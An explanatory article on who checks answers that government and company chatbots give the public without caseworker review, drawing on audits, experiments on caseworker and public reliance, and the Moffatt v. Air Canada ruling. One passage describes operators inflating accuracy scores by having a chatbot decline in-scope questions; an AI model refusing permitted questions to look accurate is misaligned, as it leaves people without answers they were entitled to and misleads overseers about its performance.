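# Who checks an AI chatbot's answers to the public when no caseworker reviews them

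## What changes when nobody reads the answer first

A chatbot is a program that answers typed questions in conversation. Tax agencies, city governments, courts, airlines and charities now offer chatbots to the public, and people use them to find out what they owe, which benefits they can claim, and which forms to send by when. The operator is the organization that offers the chatbot under its own name. The developer, usually a separate company, makes the language model, the software that produces the text.

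The public already uses government chatbots heavily. *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI models on government information, cites more than 70 million interactions with the chatbots of three US agencies. One of them, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), counted 25 million chatbot and voice-bot sessions in a single tax filing season, according to The Washington Times (2026).

In some organisations, a caseworker (a trained person who helps someone with a claim or a question) reads the AI's draft and decides whether to pass it on. A self-service chatbot's answer goes straight to a member of the public, who may act on it within a minute. If the answer is wrong, the first person to read it is the one who stands to lose by it. Without a caseworker, answers are checked only if someone else does it.

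### Prewritten answers and composed ones

Unreviewed answers were less of a worry with older chatbots. The UK Government's 2020 guidance, *Using chatbots and webchat tools*, describes menus that follow a closed script, programs that look for keywords, and more advanced programs that process ordinary sentences. The first two types are rule-based, meaning that a person writes every reply beforehand and the program only selects one. Kristi Nickodem, who teaches public law at the University of North Carolina, writes in the UNC School of Government's *Unpacking the Potential Risks of Generative AI Chatbots on Local Government Websites* that a rule-based chatbot is predictable and cannot make up new information. Its operator can therefore have a lawyer review every possible reply in advance.

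Rule-based chatbots still fail, mostly by not giving a useful answer. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, tried 53 search terms on an IRS chatbot for people with unpaid taxes or missing returns. For 44 terms, the chatbot found no match or gave a poor reply, and some terms brought up raw programming code. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) also lists 29 weak replies, some with dead links, among the 206 scripted paths the auditors followed.

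A generative chatbot uses a large language model, trained on an enormous amount of text, to compose its reply piece by piece. Each piece is a likely continuation of the question and the answer so far. The chatbot can handle phrasing that no scriptwriter foresaw, but nobody at the operator sees the answer before the person who asked does, and there is no list of answers for a lawyer to review in advance.

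A model on its own answers from its training data, which may be out of date or about another country. Most operators therefore add retrieval-augmented generation (retrieval for short), in which software first looks up official text and the model then answers from it. *GOV.UK Chat*, the official transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes how a pilot of the British government's chatbot does this. The team started with more than 700,000 web pages, removed the types likely to contain personal data, and kept about 100,000. Software split these at their headings into roughly 700,000 chunks, and a separate model turned each chunk into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a user asks a question, the system converts it in the same way, fetches the chunks with the closest numbers, and gives them to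 the language model with an instruction to ignore what it learned in training. The user gets the answer with links to the source pages.

Each of those steps can go wrong. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind and collected its mistakes in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. When they asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the search missed the passage with the explanation. After the document was split, that passage mentioned only "the country", so the search did not connect it with the Philippines, and the model answered from a vaguer passage.

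Liu and colleagues measured how often such things happen when general-purpose models search the open web. They asked ten models 4,097 multiple-choice questions drawn from 576 official pages in Canada, the United States and Australia. The best model got 78% exactly right. Five people with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 93% on a sample of 150 questions. Stronger models have come out since, so the pattern of errors is more useful than the scores. Averaged across the models, 34.5% of errors occurred when the model had not searched at all, and another 37.6% when it had searched but missed the right page. In most of the rest, the model had found the page but still answered wrongly. An operator can prevent skipped searches by making search compulsory, but models would still miss or misread pages. Between 2.3% and 4.8% of each model's errors remained even when the researchers gave the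 model only the right page.

Retrieval also cannot correct the official sources it draws on. America.gov, a chatbot that the US government launched in September 2026, uses about 29,000 government websites, and they do not always agree. In CBS News' *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, a reporter asked in three different ways about the hepatitis B shot for newborns. In December 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had dropped its recommendation that every newborn get the shot, but a federal judge paused that change in March 2026. Each time, the chatbot followed the newest page, from December, and left out the court order, so the answer was wrong even though retrieval had worked as intended.

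Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues (2026), a team in Denmark, propose a smaller role for the language model in *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment*. The model only interprets what the person types and phrases the result, while a conventional program applies rules that experts have encoded from the law. This restores something like the lawyer's list, but experts must again write out the rules, and the team acknowledges that this work kept earlier systems of this sort from spreading.

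### Four ways an answer can fail

An invented case will help distinguish the failures. A benefits agency pays a monthly grant to people who care for a disabled relative. The grant stops in any month when the carer earns more than £800 from all work combined, and carers must report a change in their hours within 14 days. Dana, who gets the grant and works in a school kitchen, asks the agency's chatbot whether she can take on an extra shift.

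After GOV.UK Chat opened to the public in May 2026, the tax expert Dan Neidle asked it whether a £1,000 rise on a salary of £99,000 would affect his tax-free childcare. According to LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*, the chatbot told him he would stay eligible because the scheme had no upper income limit. This was false, as the scheme has a limit of £100,000.

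"Yes, as long as you earn no more than £800 a month" is true but leaves out the 14 days and the fact that all of her jobs count. This failure is harder to spot than a false answer because every word agrees with the official page, and the omission can cost money. In the Danish guideline on grants for disabled students, which Chalkidis and colleagues encoded, an applicant would learn on page 14 of 21 that ignoring a request for more information will probably mean rejection.

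An accuracy score, the share of tested answers that assessors rate correct, also depends on how they mark incomplete answers. Liu and colleagues marked a response wrong if it missed even one of the correct options. The same models would have scored higher if partial answers had counted as correct.

The chatbot might instead reply that it cannot help with that question. A refusal is a failure only when the question falls within the chatbot's scope, as Dana's plainly does. An operator can raise the accuracy score by having the chatbot decline anything difficult, so the score means little without the answer rate, the share of in-scope questions that get an answer. But pushing a chatbot to answer more questions can lead it to give answers its documents don't support. Leung and colleagues asked their system which stock exchange a certain company traded on, which its documents did not say. It answered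 that the company traded on the New York Stock Exchange, apparently because some irrelevant passages mentioned New York.

Finally, Dana might get a yes on Monday and a no to the same question on Tuesday. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, and turning the randomness down does not remove all of the variation. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), a small model, GPT-4o mini, produced distinct outputs in roughly a quarter of runs with identical prompts and the randomness set to zero. Much of that variation was in wording, but substance can change too. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), small models answered the same multiple-choice question consistently only about 50% to 80% of the time, while their overall accuracy hardly changed between runs. A chatbot can therefore get steady accuracy scores and still give two people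 different answers to the same question. Both experiments used small models, and larger ones may well be more consistent.

Answers also shift because someone changes the system. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that soon after its launch, America.gov was contradicting President Trump's claim to have won the 2020 election, and then it stopped commenting on past elections. Whether the second response is a failure depends on whether a guide to federal services should cover past elections. The operator should decide that and publish the decision.

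### One question, four chances to check it

The first chance to catch a bad answer to Dana comes before the chatbot opens to the public. Agency staff can write a few hundred likely questions, have benefits experts confirm the right answers, and compare the chatbot's replies with those answers. This test would catch "no earnings limit" if it included a question about earnings. Staff cannot anticipate every question, and the British officials warned in 2020 that accuracy might drop once real users made requests beyond a chatbot's scope. A correct reply in testing also does not guarantee that the next reply will be correct.

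Errors can also be caught in the few seconds while the answer is being generated. GOV.UK Chat runs each draft through a further language-model check of its tone, its quality and any advice in it, and releases only drafts that pass. A check like this can stop an answer that contradicts the retrieved text. But if the chunk with the 14-day rule wasn't retrieved, the checking model has no more information than the model that wrote the draft.

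Dana herself can then check the answer before she accepts the shift. The "Human review" entry in DSIT's transparency record describes a check by the user, who sees which pages informed the answer and is encouraged to verify it there. Dana can follow a link, but she would have to read the whole page to notice that the reply left out the reporting deadline, and the chatbot was supposed to save her that reading. Nickodem asks whether a chatbot is useful on a government website at all if people need a second layer of verification to trust it.

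The last chance to catch a false answer is to review the logs afterwards. The GOV.UK Chat team stores questions and answers for 12 months and can read them. Log review can find Dana's false answer, whether staff read a sample or use an automated judge (a language model that grades another model's answers) to flag suspect ones. By then she has been working the extra shift for weeks, so the review helps later users rather than her.

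A caseworker used to check the answer before it went out, and did part of Dana's checking as well. Suppose she earns £640 a month at the school and another £100 cleaning for a neighbour, which she does not think of as a job. The shift would add £120. Counting only her school wages, she would stay under the £800 limit, but the cleaning takes her over it. Only Dana knows about the cleaning, and she does not know that it matters. A decent caseworker would ask whether she had any other work. Caseworkers miss things too, and experiments have measured how much, but the conversation at least gave someone who knew the rules a chance to learn the facts. Someone reading the chatbot's log later sees a correct statement of the limit and cannot tell that it misled her.

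The conversational form makes this worse. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, observed in *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) that people who type in their own facts may assume the reply has taken all of them into account. People also include mistaken beliefs in their questions. If Dana writes "since my cleaning money doesn't count, can I take the shift?", a caseworker will question whether the money counts. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) reports that many legal question-answering systems with retrieval accepted this kind of false premise in tests and built an answer on it.

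The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (2025) tells departments that where nobody can review answers in real time, as with chatbots, they must include human control at other stages. They must test the tool fully before launch, check it regularly once it is live, and give users a way to report problems that leads to a human review.

### Checking, paying and correcting

Suppose Dana takes the shift because of a false answer from the chatbot, and three months later the agency asks for three months of grant back. People tend to confuse three duties here: checking answers, bearing the loss when an answer is wrong, and correcting the error and telling those who received it.

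Who bears the loss depends partly on what lawyers call reliance, meaning whether the law protects someone who acted on a statement as if it were true. A tribunal can decide that even if nobody checked the chatbot's answers, and an agency that checks its chatbot every week can still refuse to waive Dana's debt. A disclaimer may move the loss onto her without making any answer more accurate.

In separate recommendations, ACUS said that agencies should periodically review their tools' content, correct errors promptly, and keep a public archive explaining each update. They should let users save a dated record of the conversation, which Dana would need to prove what she had read. They should also consider whether to protect people from penalties if they relied on an answer in good faith, and state their position prominently. The recommendations are weakest on notifying people who received a wrong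 answer. An archive of corrections helps only those who think to check it, and after an anonymous web chat the operator has a log of the wrong answer but no way to contact the user.

Chalkidis and colleagues argue that a municipality that operates a chatbot cannot reasonably be held responsible for a reply that comes without valid legal reasoning. They conclude that a language model should never decide anything for citizens on its own. This is a weaker argument for excusing an operator that has launched one anyway, since Dana had even less ability to inspect the reasoning than the operator did.

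### Who could hold the duty to check

Testing before launch doesn't cover the answers a chatbot gives afterward, and complaints come only from people who notice that something is wrong. The remaining safeguard is a standing verification duty, which requires a named person or body to keep checking answers whether or not anyone has complained. Nobody had this duty for the IRS chatbot, which the agency introduced in December 2021. TIGTA found that nobody had ever assessed its accuracy. At the end of a session, the chatbot asked whether the information had helped, then thanked people for feedback that the agency was "collecting". When the auditors asked for the results, IRS officials said they neither collected nor reviewed them.

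The person asking the question could check the answer. Dana sees every answer she gets, has the most to lose and knows about the cleaning job. But she came because she did not know the rules, and she sees only her own conversation, so she cannot tell whether a thousand other carers have received the same wrong answer.

The operator has the logs, the official pages and staff who know the benefit, and it can change the chatbot the same day. But it would be assessing its own chatbot, and it has a reason to defend the launch.

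A developer understands its model best and can improve it for every operator at once, but has no particular knowledge of carers' grants and may never see the conversations. In the GOV.UK Chat pilot, the developer, Anthropic, gave advice and engineering support, while its model ran in an account the government controlled.

Outside auditors have no stake in a chatbot's launch, but their audits are infrequent and slow. TIGTA's staff tested the IRS chatbot in March 2025, raised its faults with the agency that June and published their report a year later. That timetable is tolerable for a chatbot with prewritten replies, which stay the same until someone rewrites them. It is less suited to America.gov, which changed how it handled questions about past elections within days of its launch.

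## What caseworkers and members of the public notice: the experiments

A caseworker who reads a chatbot's draft, or a member of the public who reads its answer alone, can stop an error only by noticing it. The best evidence on caseworkers comes from one experiment with realistic benefits questions. Comparable studies of the public using an agency's own chatbot are rare, so the evidence on the public comes mostly from studies of medical advice and web search, and from a trial that added chatbots to government web pages.

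### Caseworkers with right and wrong suggestions

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested caseworkers who help clients apply for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, or food stamps), which helps low-income US households buy food. The caseworkers worked for nonprofit organizations in the Los Angeles area and did not decide claims. They help with a dozen or more programs, so few of them can become expert in any one, and a chatbot could be most useful for questions they rarely get.

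The team needed hard questions with known answers. It used the language model GPT-4 to draft multiple-choice questions from government records of mistakes that state agencies often make in SNAP cases, such as overlooking income or misapplying a deduction. Experts who audit SNAP cases revised the drafts, and at least two of them confirmed each answer. The set has 770 questions, each with four or five options and a card describing an imaginary client's age, gender, citizenship, work and disability status.

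Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers answered 45 of these questions each. A control group of 31 saw only the question and the card. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The suggestions appeared gradually, as if from a live chatbot, but the team had collected them from two models in advance. For each question it chose the most helpful correct answer and, for 35 questions, also the most plausible wrong one. The team varied how many wrong suggestions each caseworker saw, setting the chatbot's accuracy at one of ten levels from 53% (21 wrong out of 45) to 100%, so the results stay useful as models improve.

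Without chatbot suggestions, the caseworkers got 49% right; guessing would have scored 20% to 25%. Those with the weakest chatbots (53% to 73% accurate) averaged 57%. Those with middling ones (80% to 93%) averaged 73%, and those with the best (96% to 100%) averaged 76%.

Between the middling and the best group, the chatbots' average accuracy rose by about 11 points, but the caseworkers' rose by only 3. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau", where underreliance means passing over correct help. On hard questions, caseworkers who were given only correct suggestions still got only 65% right.

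Automation bias is the opposite mistake, in which a person accepts a machine's suggestion over their own better judgment. To measure the harm from wrong suggestions, the team looked at the 35 questions for which it had one. These were harder than the rest, and unaided caseworkers got 38% of them right. With a wrong suggestion on the screen, caseworkers got 18.5% right, a fall of 19.5 points (the paper's text puts it at 18). With a correct one they got 73%. The effect depended heavily on how hard the question was:

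| Questions | No suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Correct suggestion | Break-even chatbot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 29.7% | 85.4% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 22.2% | 79.1% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 13.2% | 67.7% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38% | 18.5% | 72.9% | 36% |

The last column is calculated from the other three. If a chatbot is right a share *p* of the time, caseworkers who use it should score *p* × (score with a correct suggestion) + (1 − *p*) × (score with a wrong one). The break-even accuracy is the *p* at which this equals their unaided score. A chatbot that is right one time in five already helps caseworkers on hard questions, but it has to be right more than four times in five to help on easy ones.

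The figures for easy questions are unreliable. There were only four such questions, and the team classed them as easy because the control group had done well on them, which probably inflates that group's score. The direction of the effect is still plausible, since a wrong suggestion does most damage where the caseworker would otherwise have known the answer.

The caseworkers could not tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. After the test, each estimated how many of the suggestions had been correct. The correlation between these estimates and the true figure was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. On average, they reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and there was no significant difference in how often they agreed with better and worse chatbots. The number of suggestions a caseworker had already accepted predicted whether they would accept the next one.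 Years of experience made little difference.

The response times are consistent with this. The median time per question was 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without. Caseworkers must have spent some of the 37 seconds reading the suggestion, so they probably spent less time working out the answer themselves.

Four questions in each test resembled the case of Dana, the carer whose cleaning job takes her over the earnings limit, because the correct answer depended on the client's circumstances. For example, an older client can deduct the cost of traveling to a medical appointment, but a younger client without a disability cannot. Although the deciding fact was printed on a card in front of them, caseworkers got only about 33% of these questions right unaided, and about 7% when given a wrong suggestion.

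### What the caseworker's check is worth

When the chatbot's suggestion was wrong, caseworkers still answered correctly less than one time in five across the 35 questions, and only three times in ten on the easy ones. Caseworker review, which self-service removes, therefore stops some errors but lets many through. The chatbot did not cause all of those errors, because most caseworkers would have answered the hard questions wrong without it.

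Based on the group sizes in the paper, caseworkers with the middling chatbots would have averaged about 87% if they had copied every suggestion, but they scored 73%. Even those with the weakest chatbots would have reached about 63% by copying, compared with the 57% they scored. On this measure, sending the chatbot's answer straight to the client would have produced more correct answers than having a caseworker review it.

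An operator could fairly cite that in favor of self-service, but only for questions that include every relevant fact. The experiment supplied those facts and a short list of answers, exactly one of which was correct. A real client leaves things out, as Dana would, and a caseworker can ask about them. The multiple-choice format also made the chatbot look more accurate. A real chatbot for caseworkers, made by the American company Nava, inspired the study. It got 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions right, but only 76% of a comparable set without the options, often because it focused on irrelevant details.

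The experiment probably also understates what a careful caseworker would catch. The team asked participants not to use search engines or other outside tools, yet nearly half normally search Google more than once a day to answer clients' questions. The suggestions lacked the quotations from policy documents that Nava's chatbot supplies, and the participants' answers had no real consequences. About 37% of participants failed an attention check midway through the test, though leaving them out hardly changes the results. No clients took part, so the study cannot show whether anyone gained or lost benefits as a result of the answers.

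Doctors had similarly mixed results. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians who assess skin conditions each worked through 16 questions with an AI tool that cited its sources. The invitation did not tell them that some of the answers and citations were wrong. Their accuracy improved overall, but they also relied on false answers.

### A chatbot that caseworkers stopped opening

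In the experiment, a suggestion came with every question, but in an office caseworkers have to decide to ask for one. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues describe a 14-week pilot of Nava's chatbot with 61 caseworkers at six organizations in Los Angeles County. About 65% of them used it, and they sent an average of 14 prompts each, or roughly one a week. Use declined over time and varied by site. The heaviest users worked at organizations that took part in training and kept reminding staff about the tool, and where colleagues helped each other with it.

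Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) lists reasons besides underreliance that caseworkers gave for the decline. Some ran benefit checks only once or twice a month and forgot the tool existed. Others felt they already knew the answer, or wanted details of local shelters and hotlines, which the chatbot did not have. Some preferred to check official websites themselves. Others feared passing on outdated rules and asked for a "last updated" date on every answer, which would have helped with checking.

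Nava designed the chatbot to quote its sources so that caseworkers could verify its answers. Nava PBC's *Assistive Chatbot* also quotes a caseworker who praised it for sparing them the search elsewhere. Opening the source for every answer would use up most of the time saved, but a caseworker who never does so passes on the chatbot's answers unreviewed.

The published headline result is that the chatbot improves accuracy by an average of 40%. This figure comes from the experiment, not the pilot, and is the relative gain from 49% to 70% across all 94 caseworkers who saw suggestions. More than half of them had chatbots that were at least 96% accurate. With the weakest chatbots, the gain was 8 percentage points.

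### The public on government web pages

In November 2023 the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organization that tests public policy by experiment, asked 5,019 UK adults to look up answers on government web pages. BIT's *AI chatbots in public services* (2023) had two tasks. In one, a landlord raised the rent by 35% three months into a one-year tenancy, and the tenant wanted to know whether that was legal. The other was about a child with constipation. Participants answered three multiple-choice questions on each.

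A control group of 1,090 people saw only the web page. The other four groups, of roughly 900 to 1,000 people each, also had a chatbot that used an OpenAI model and answered from that page. One group had a plain chat window in the corner, and another had the same window with a cartoon character. The third group's chatbot filled the top of the page. The fourth group had this large version with a warning in the first message, which explained how the chatbot worked and the limits of AI advice.

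Only about 40% of the people who had a chatbot sent it a message. The groups with a chatbot scored slightly lower than the control group. BIT read the conversations and found that inaccurate answers were not the reason. Its best guess was that the chatbot distracted people from a short, clear page. People who used the chatbot scored higher than those who ignored it, but they may have been the more diligent participants.

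The warning had no visible effect on trust. In both groups with the large chatbot, 59% agreed that AI is trustworthy, whether or not they had seen the warning, compared with 46% in the control group. BIT noted that the government's own testers of GOV.UK Chat had also trusted its answers despite warnings. BIT worried that people who trust a tool put in less effort.

The trial is only indirect evidence on checking. The chatbot's answers were accurate, so there were few errors to catch, and the question about trust concerned AI in general, not the answers people had just read. Many participants also had little experience of chatbots at the time. The trial does show that an operator cannot judge a chatbot by its answers alone, because people with access to correct answers still did slightly worse.

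### The public with medical questions

A trial led by the University of Oxford (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*) found a much larger gap between what a model can answer and what people get from it. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them one or two of ten written scenarios. Each scenario described a person's symptoms, daily life and medical history, with more detail than the case required. Participants had to choose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had agreed beforehand on the right course of action, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

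Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

When the team gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The group without a model did better at naming conditions and about as well at choosing what to do.

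The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants, well below their scores when they were given the whole scenario. Participants often had not told them enough. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with only part of the necessary information, and participants added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the models' answers.

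Participants also missed correct conditions when they chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant, asked to justify a choice, said the AI had seemed confident.

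Two participants described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The model correctly told one to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Neither could have known about the other's conversation.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in about 61% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their results on each scenario barely predicted how real people would do on it. An operator that tests its chatbot only with simulated users could therefore miss these failures.

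The models in this trial date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger. The team expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but did not know whether people would benefit, since lack of knowledge had not been the problem. Better follow-up questions could close some of the gap. The participants were also paid £2.25 to act out a role. Someone with a real headache might describe it more fully, or might panic and describe it worse.

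### The case for relying on the reader

Operators who leave the checking to the user have a reasonable argument, since Dana sees every answer she gets and knows her own circumstances. Adding a link to the official page takes the operator almost no effort, and she can open it with one click.

People may even tell a chatbot things they would keep from an official. In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people who had dealt with SNAP and been rejected at least once. Some caseworkers had made applicants feel like criminals, and participants expected to speak more freely to a machine. If so, Dana might mention her cleaning money to a chatbot but not to the agency. However, the group was small and recruited through an online forum, and participants were describing expectations. Jo and colleagues noted that participants often had no clear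 evidence for preferring caseworkers or AI.

The Oxford results undermine the argument from personal knowledge. Participants had every fact on the page in front of them but left out the ones that mattered, because they did not know which facts were important. Dana is in the same position. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview their patients for this reason. A chatbot that asked every carer about other paid work would help Dana more than a reminder to check the answer.

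People hardly ever follow the link, though doing so takes little effort. Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, analyzed the browsing records of 900 US adults for March 2025. About 18% of their 68,879 different Google searches produced an AI summary above the usual results. According to Pew's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, people clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to such pages. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary, and were more likely to stop browsing altogether (26% against 16%). Pew's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026) reports that 60% of US adults say they read these summaries.

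*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which reports the same pattern, counted only clicks on the first three sources in a summary, so the true share is a little higher than 1%. Many searches are also for trivial facts, such as a film's release date, that people have no need to verify. Carers asking about their grant would surely click more often.

Experiments with chatbots find higher but still low rates of checking. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), researchers observed people using several chatbots that cite sources. ChatGPT's users checked references most, but they hovered over one only about 22% of the time and clicked one about 12% of the time. Participants often agreed with an answer without looking at the references, including when they used systems whose references were less accurate. Average satisfaction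 ratings were nonetheless mostly above 4.

User satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a chatbot's answers are correct. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of experiments on how people respond to AI errors, describes a study by Spatharioti and colleagues in which participants chose cars using either an AI search tool or an ordinary search engine. Those with the AI tool reported a better experience even when their decisions were less accurate. If an operator asks users whether an answer helped, many who received a wrong answer will say it did.

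Part of the problem is the number of claims to check. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an estimate that almost 90% of the utterances in conversations of this kind contain a claim worth checking. Users won't check them all, and earlier research suggests that they tend to skip answers that match what they already believe. If Dana already thinks her cleaning money doesn't count, she may not check a wrong answer that confirms it.

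Links can also reassure people who never open them. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which showing sources alongside an AI's answers made people more confident in their own responses and appeared to make the AI more credible. That confidence is misplaced when the linked page contradicts the answer, which people can discover only by opening the page.

Blanchard and colleagues, however, found that source citations were among the cues that most reliably reduced reliance on wrong answers. This probably differs from the browsing data because participants in an experiment have been asked to get the answer right and often have little else to do, whereas someone looking up a rule between shifts is trying to finish a task. So links are worth having, but an operator should expect them to work less well in ordinary use than in an experiment.

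### Warnings, confidence scores and better clues

Most operators rely on a general warning that the chatbot may make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues separate three things such a warning might change: whether people doubt an answer, whether they check it, and whether they act on it. The warning is meant to make people doubt the answer, but it helps only if that doubt also changes whether they check it and act on it.

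Caseworkers and members of the public mostly do not notice a chatbot's mistakes. In an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues that the review covers, medical students took the AI's diagnostic advice just as readily with or without the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. When Spearing and colleagues drew people's attention to sources, participants became more skeptical of AI in general, but particular pieces of AI-generated misinformation influenced them about as much as before. Across the studies in the review, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of any measure.

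*The Transparency Trap* (2026) also found disclaimers ineffective in high-stakes decisions, among respondents who were mostly young, highly educated and comfortable with technology. The study is weak evidence because it had only 52 respondents, relied on their own ratings of trust, and did not measure whether they had read the disclaimer. But its result matches those from the medical students and BIT's much larger trial, even though the three studies had quite different designs.

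A general warning appears on correct and incorrect answers alike, so it doesn't help Dana tell whether the answer in front of her is right. If it did make her more cautious, she would also discount correct answers. Gosciak and colleagues raise this worry about their caseworkers because they consider unused correct suggestions a bigger problem than accepted wrong ones.

A confidence score at least varies from one answer to the next. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers matched a model's explanations to its internal confidence, and users' confidence came closer to the model's accuracy. But better-placed confidence doesn't always lead to better decisions. Gosciak and colleagues cite earlier work in which confidence scores affected trust but did little to improve accuracy, because people and the machine went wrong on similar cases. A user who sees a low score and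 doesn't know the answer still needs somebody to ask. A model can also give a wrong answer a high score, and then the score makes matters worse.

Explanations can themselves do harm, because they make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check. Kim and colleagues, another team in the review, found that when a model explained its answers, people relied on them more, whether or not they were correct, and asked fewer follow-up questions.

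More specific clues seem to work better. Cabrera and colleagues found that telling users which kinds of cases an AI system tended to get wrong helped them spot its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three areas of work. The evidence is still limited, because most of the experiments in the review recorded what people decided but not whether they had checked anything, and none compared how closely people scrutinize different kinds of content.

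For Dana, such a clue might be a note under the answer that the chatbot often overlooks income from second jobs. That could prompt her to mention the cleaning or call the agency. But the agency can write such a note only if it knows what mistakes its chatbot makes. Somebody on its staff has to test the chatbot and read its logs to find out.

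## Moffatt v. Air Canada: a tribunal makes the company answer for its chatbot

People rarely check a chatbot's answer, even when it links to its source. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a dispute over two plane tickets, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in the Canadian province of British Columbia, considered whether the law expects them to. The tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger who had followed its chatbot's advice, although the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct rule. The passenger had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the case from written submissions.

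### Two tickets and a link

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to people traveling because of a death in the immediate family. Moffatt asked the chatbot about these bereavement fares and kept a screenshot of the reply. According to the reply, customers who needed to travel immediately, or had already traveled, could get the reduced rate by sending in a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued".

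In the chatbot's reply, the words "bereavement fares" linked to a page called "Bereavement travel". According to that page, the airline did not accept requests for these fares after the trip.

Moffatt also phoned Air Canada that day, and a representative said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. There was no evidence that the representative said anything about claiming it afterward, so speaking to a person apparently did not reveal the chatbot's mistake. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, five days later, a ticket back for $845.38, then applied for the refund the day before flying home.

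The airline refused. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent the screenshot, a representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what two tickets at $380 plus taxes and charges would have cost. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. The damages should have been $20 higher on the decision's own figures, because Rivers's total for the two tickets Moffatt bought was $10 too low and the total for the reduced outbound ticket was $10 too high.

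### The five things Moffatt had to prove

Moffatt did not name a legal ground for the claim, but Rivers treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which means causing someone a loss through a careless false statement. Canadian law requires the claimant to show that each of five things is more likely true than not.

The first is a duty of care, which Rivers found in the ordinary relationship between a company and its customer. The second, an untrue or misleading statement, was easy to establish because the chatbot's reply contradicted the airline's web page.

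The claimant must also show that the company made the statement carelessly. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate, but this is the least supported part of the decision. The airline had not explained what kind of chatbot it was, and the decision mentions no evidence about testing. Moffatt had the burden of proof but no way to learn these facts. In practice, it was enough that the chatbot's answer was wrong and Air Canada described no precautions.

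Fourth, Moffatt had to have reasonably relied on the answer. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare, and noted that Moffatt had asked about the discount beforehand and then followed the chatbot's instructions closely. The last element was loss, and Moffatt's loss was the difference in price. Air Canada disputed the $380 figure but did not offer another, so Rivers assumed the airline had no evidence of a different fare.

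Nothing in the decision establishes that AI invented the reply, though many later accounts describe it that way. Moffatt used the chatbot some weeks before ChatGPT came out, and someone at the airline may have written the sentence. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treats the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Whether the reply was written in advance or composed by the chatbot matters for the question of care, because a false reply is harder to excuse if staff could have read it before launch. If a chatbot composes its answers, the company would have to show some other kind of checking, and Rivers had no reason to consider what kind would be enough.

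### "The right answer was on our website"

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The well-known claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, is tribunal member Rivers's interpretation of this argument. He called it "a remarkable submission" and answered that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

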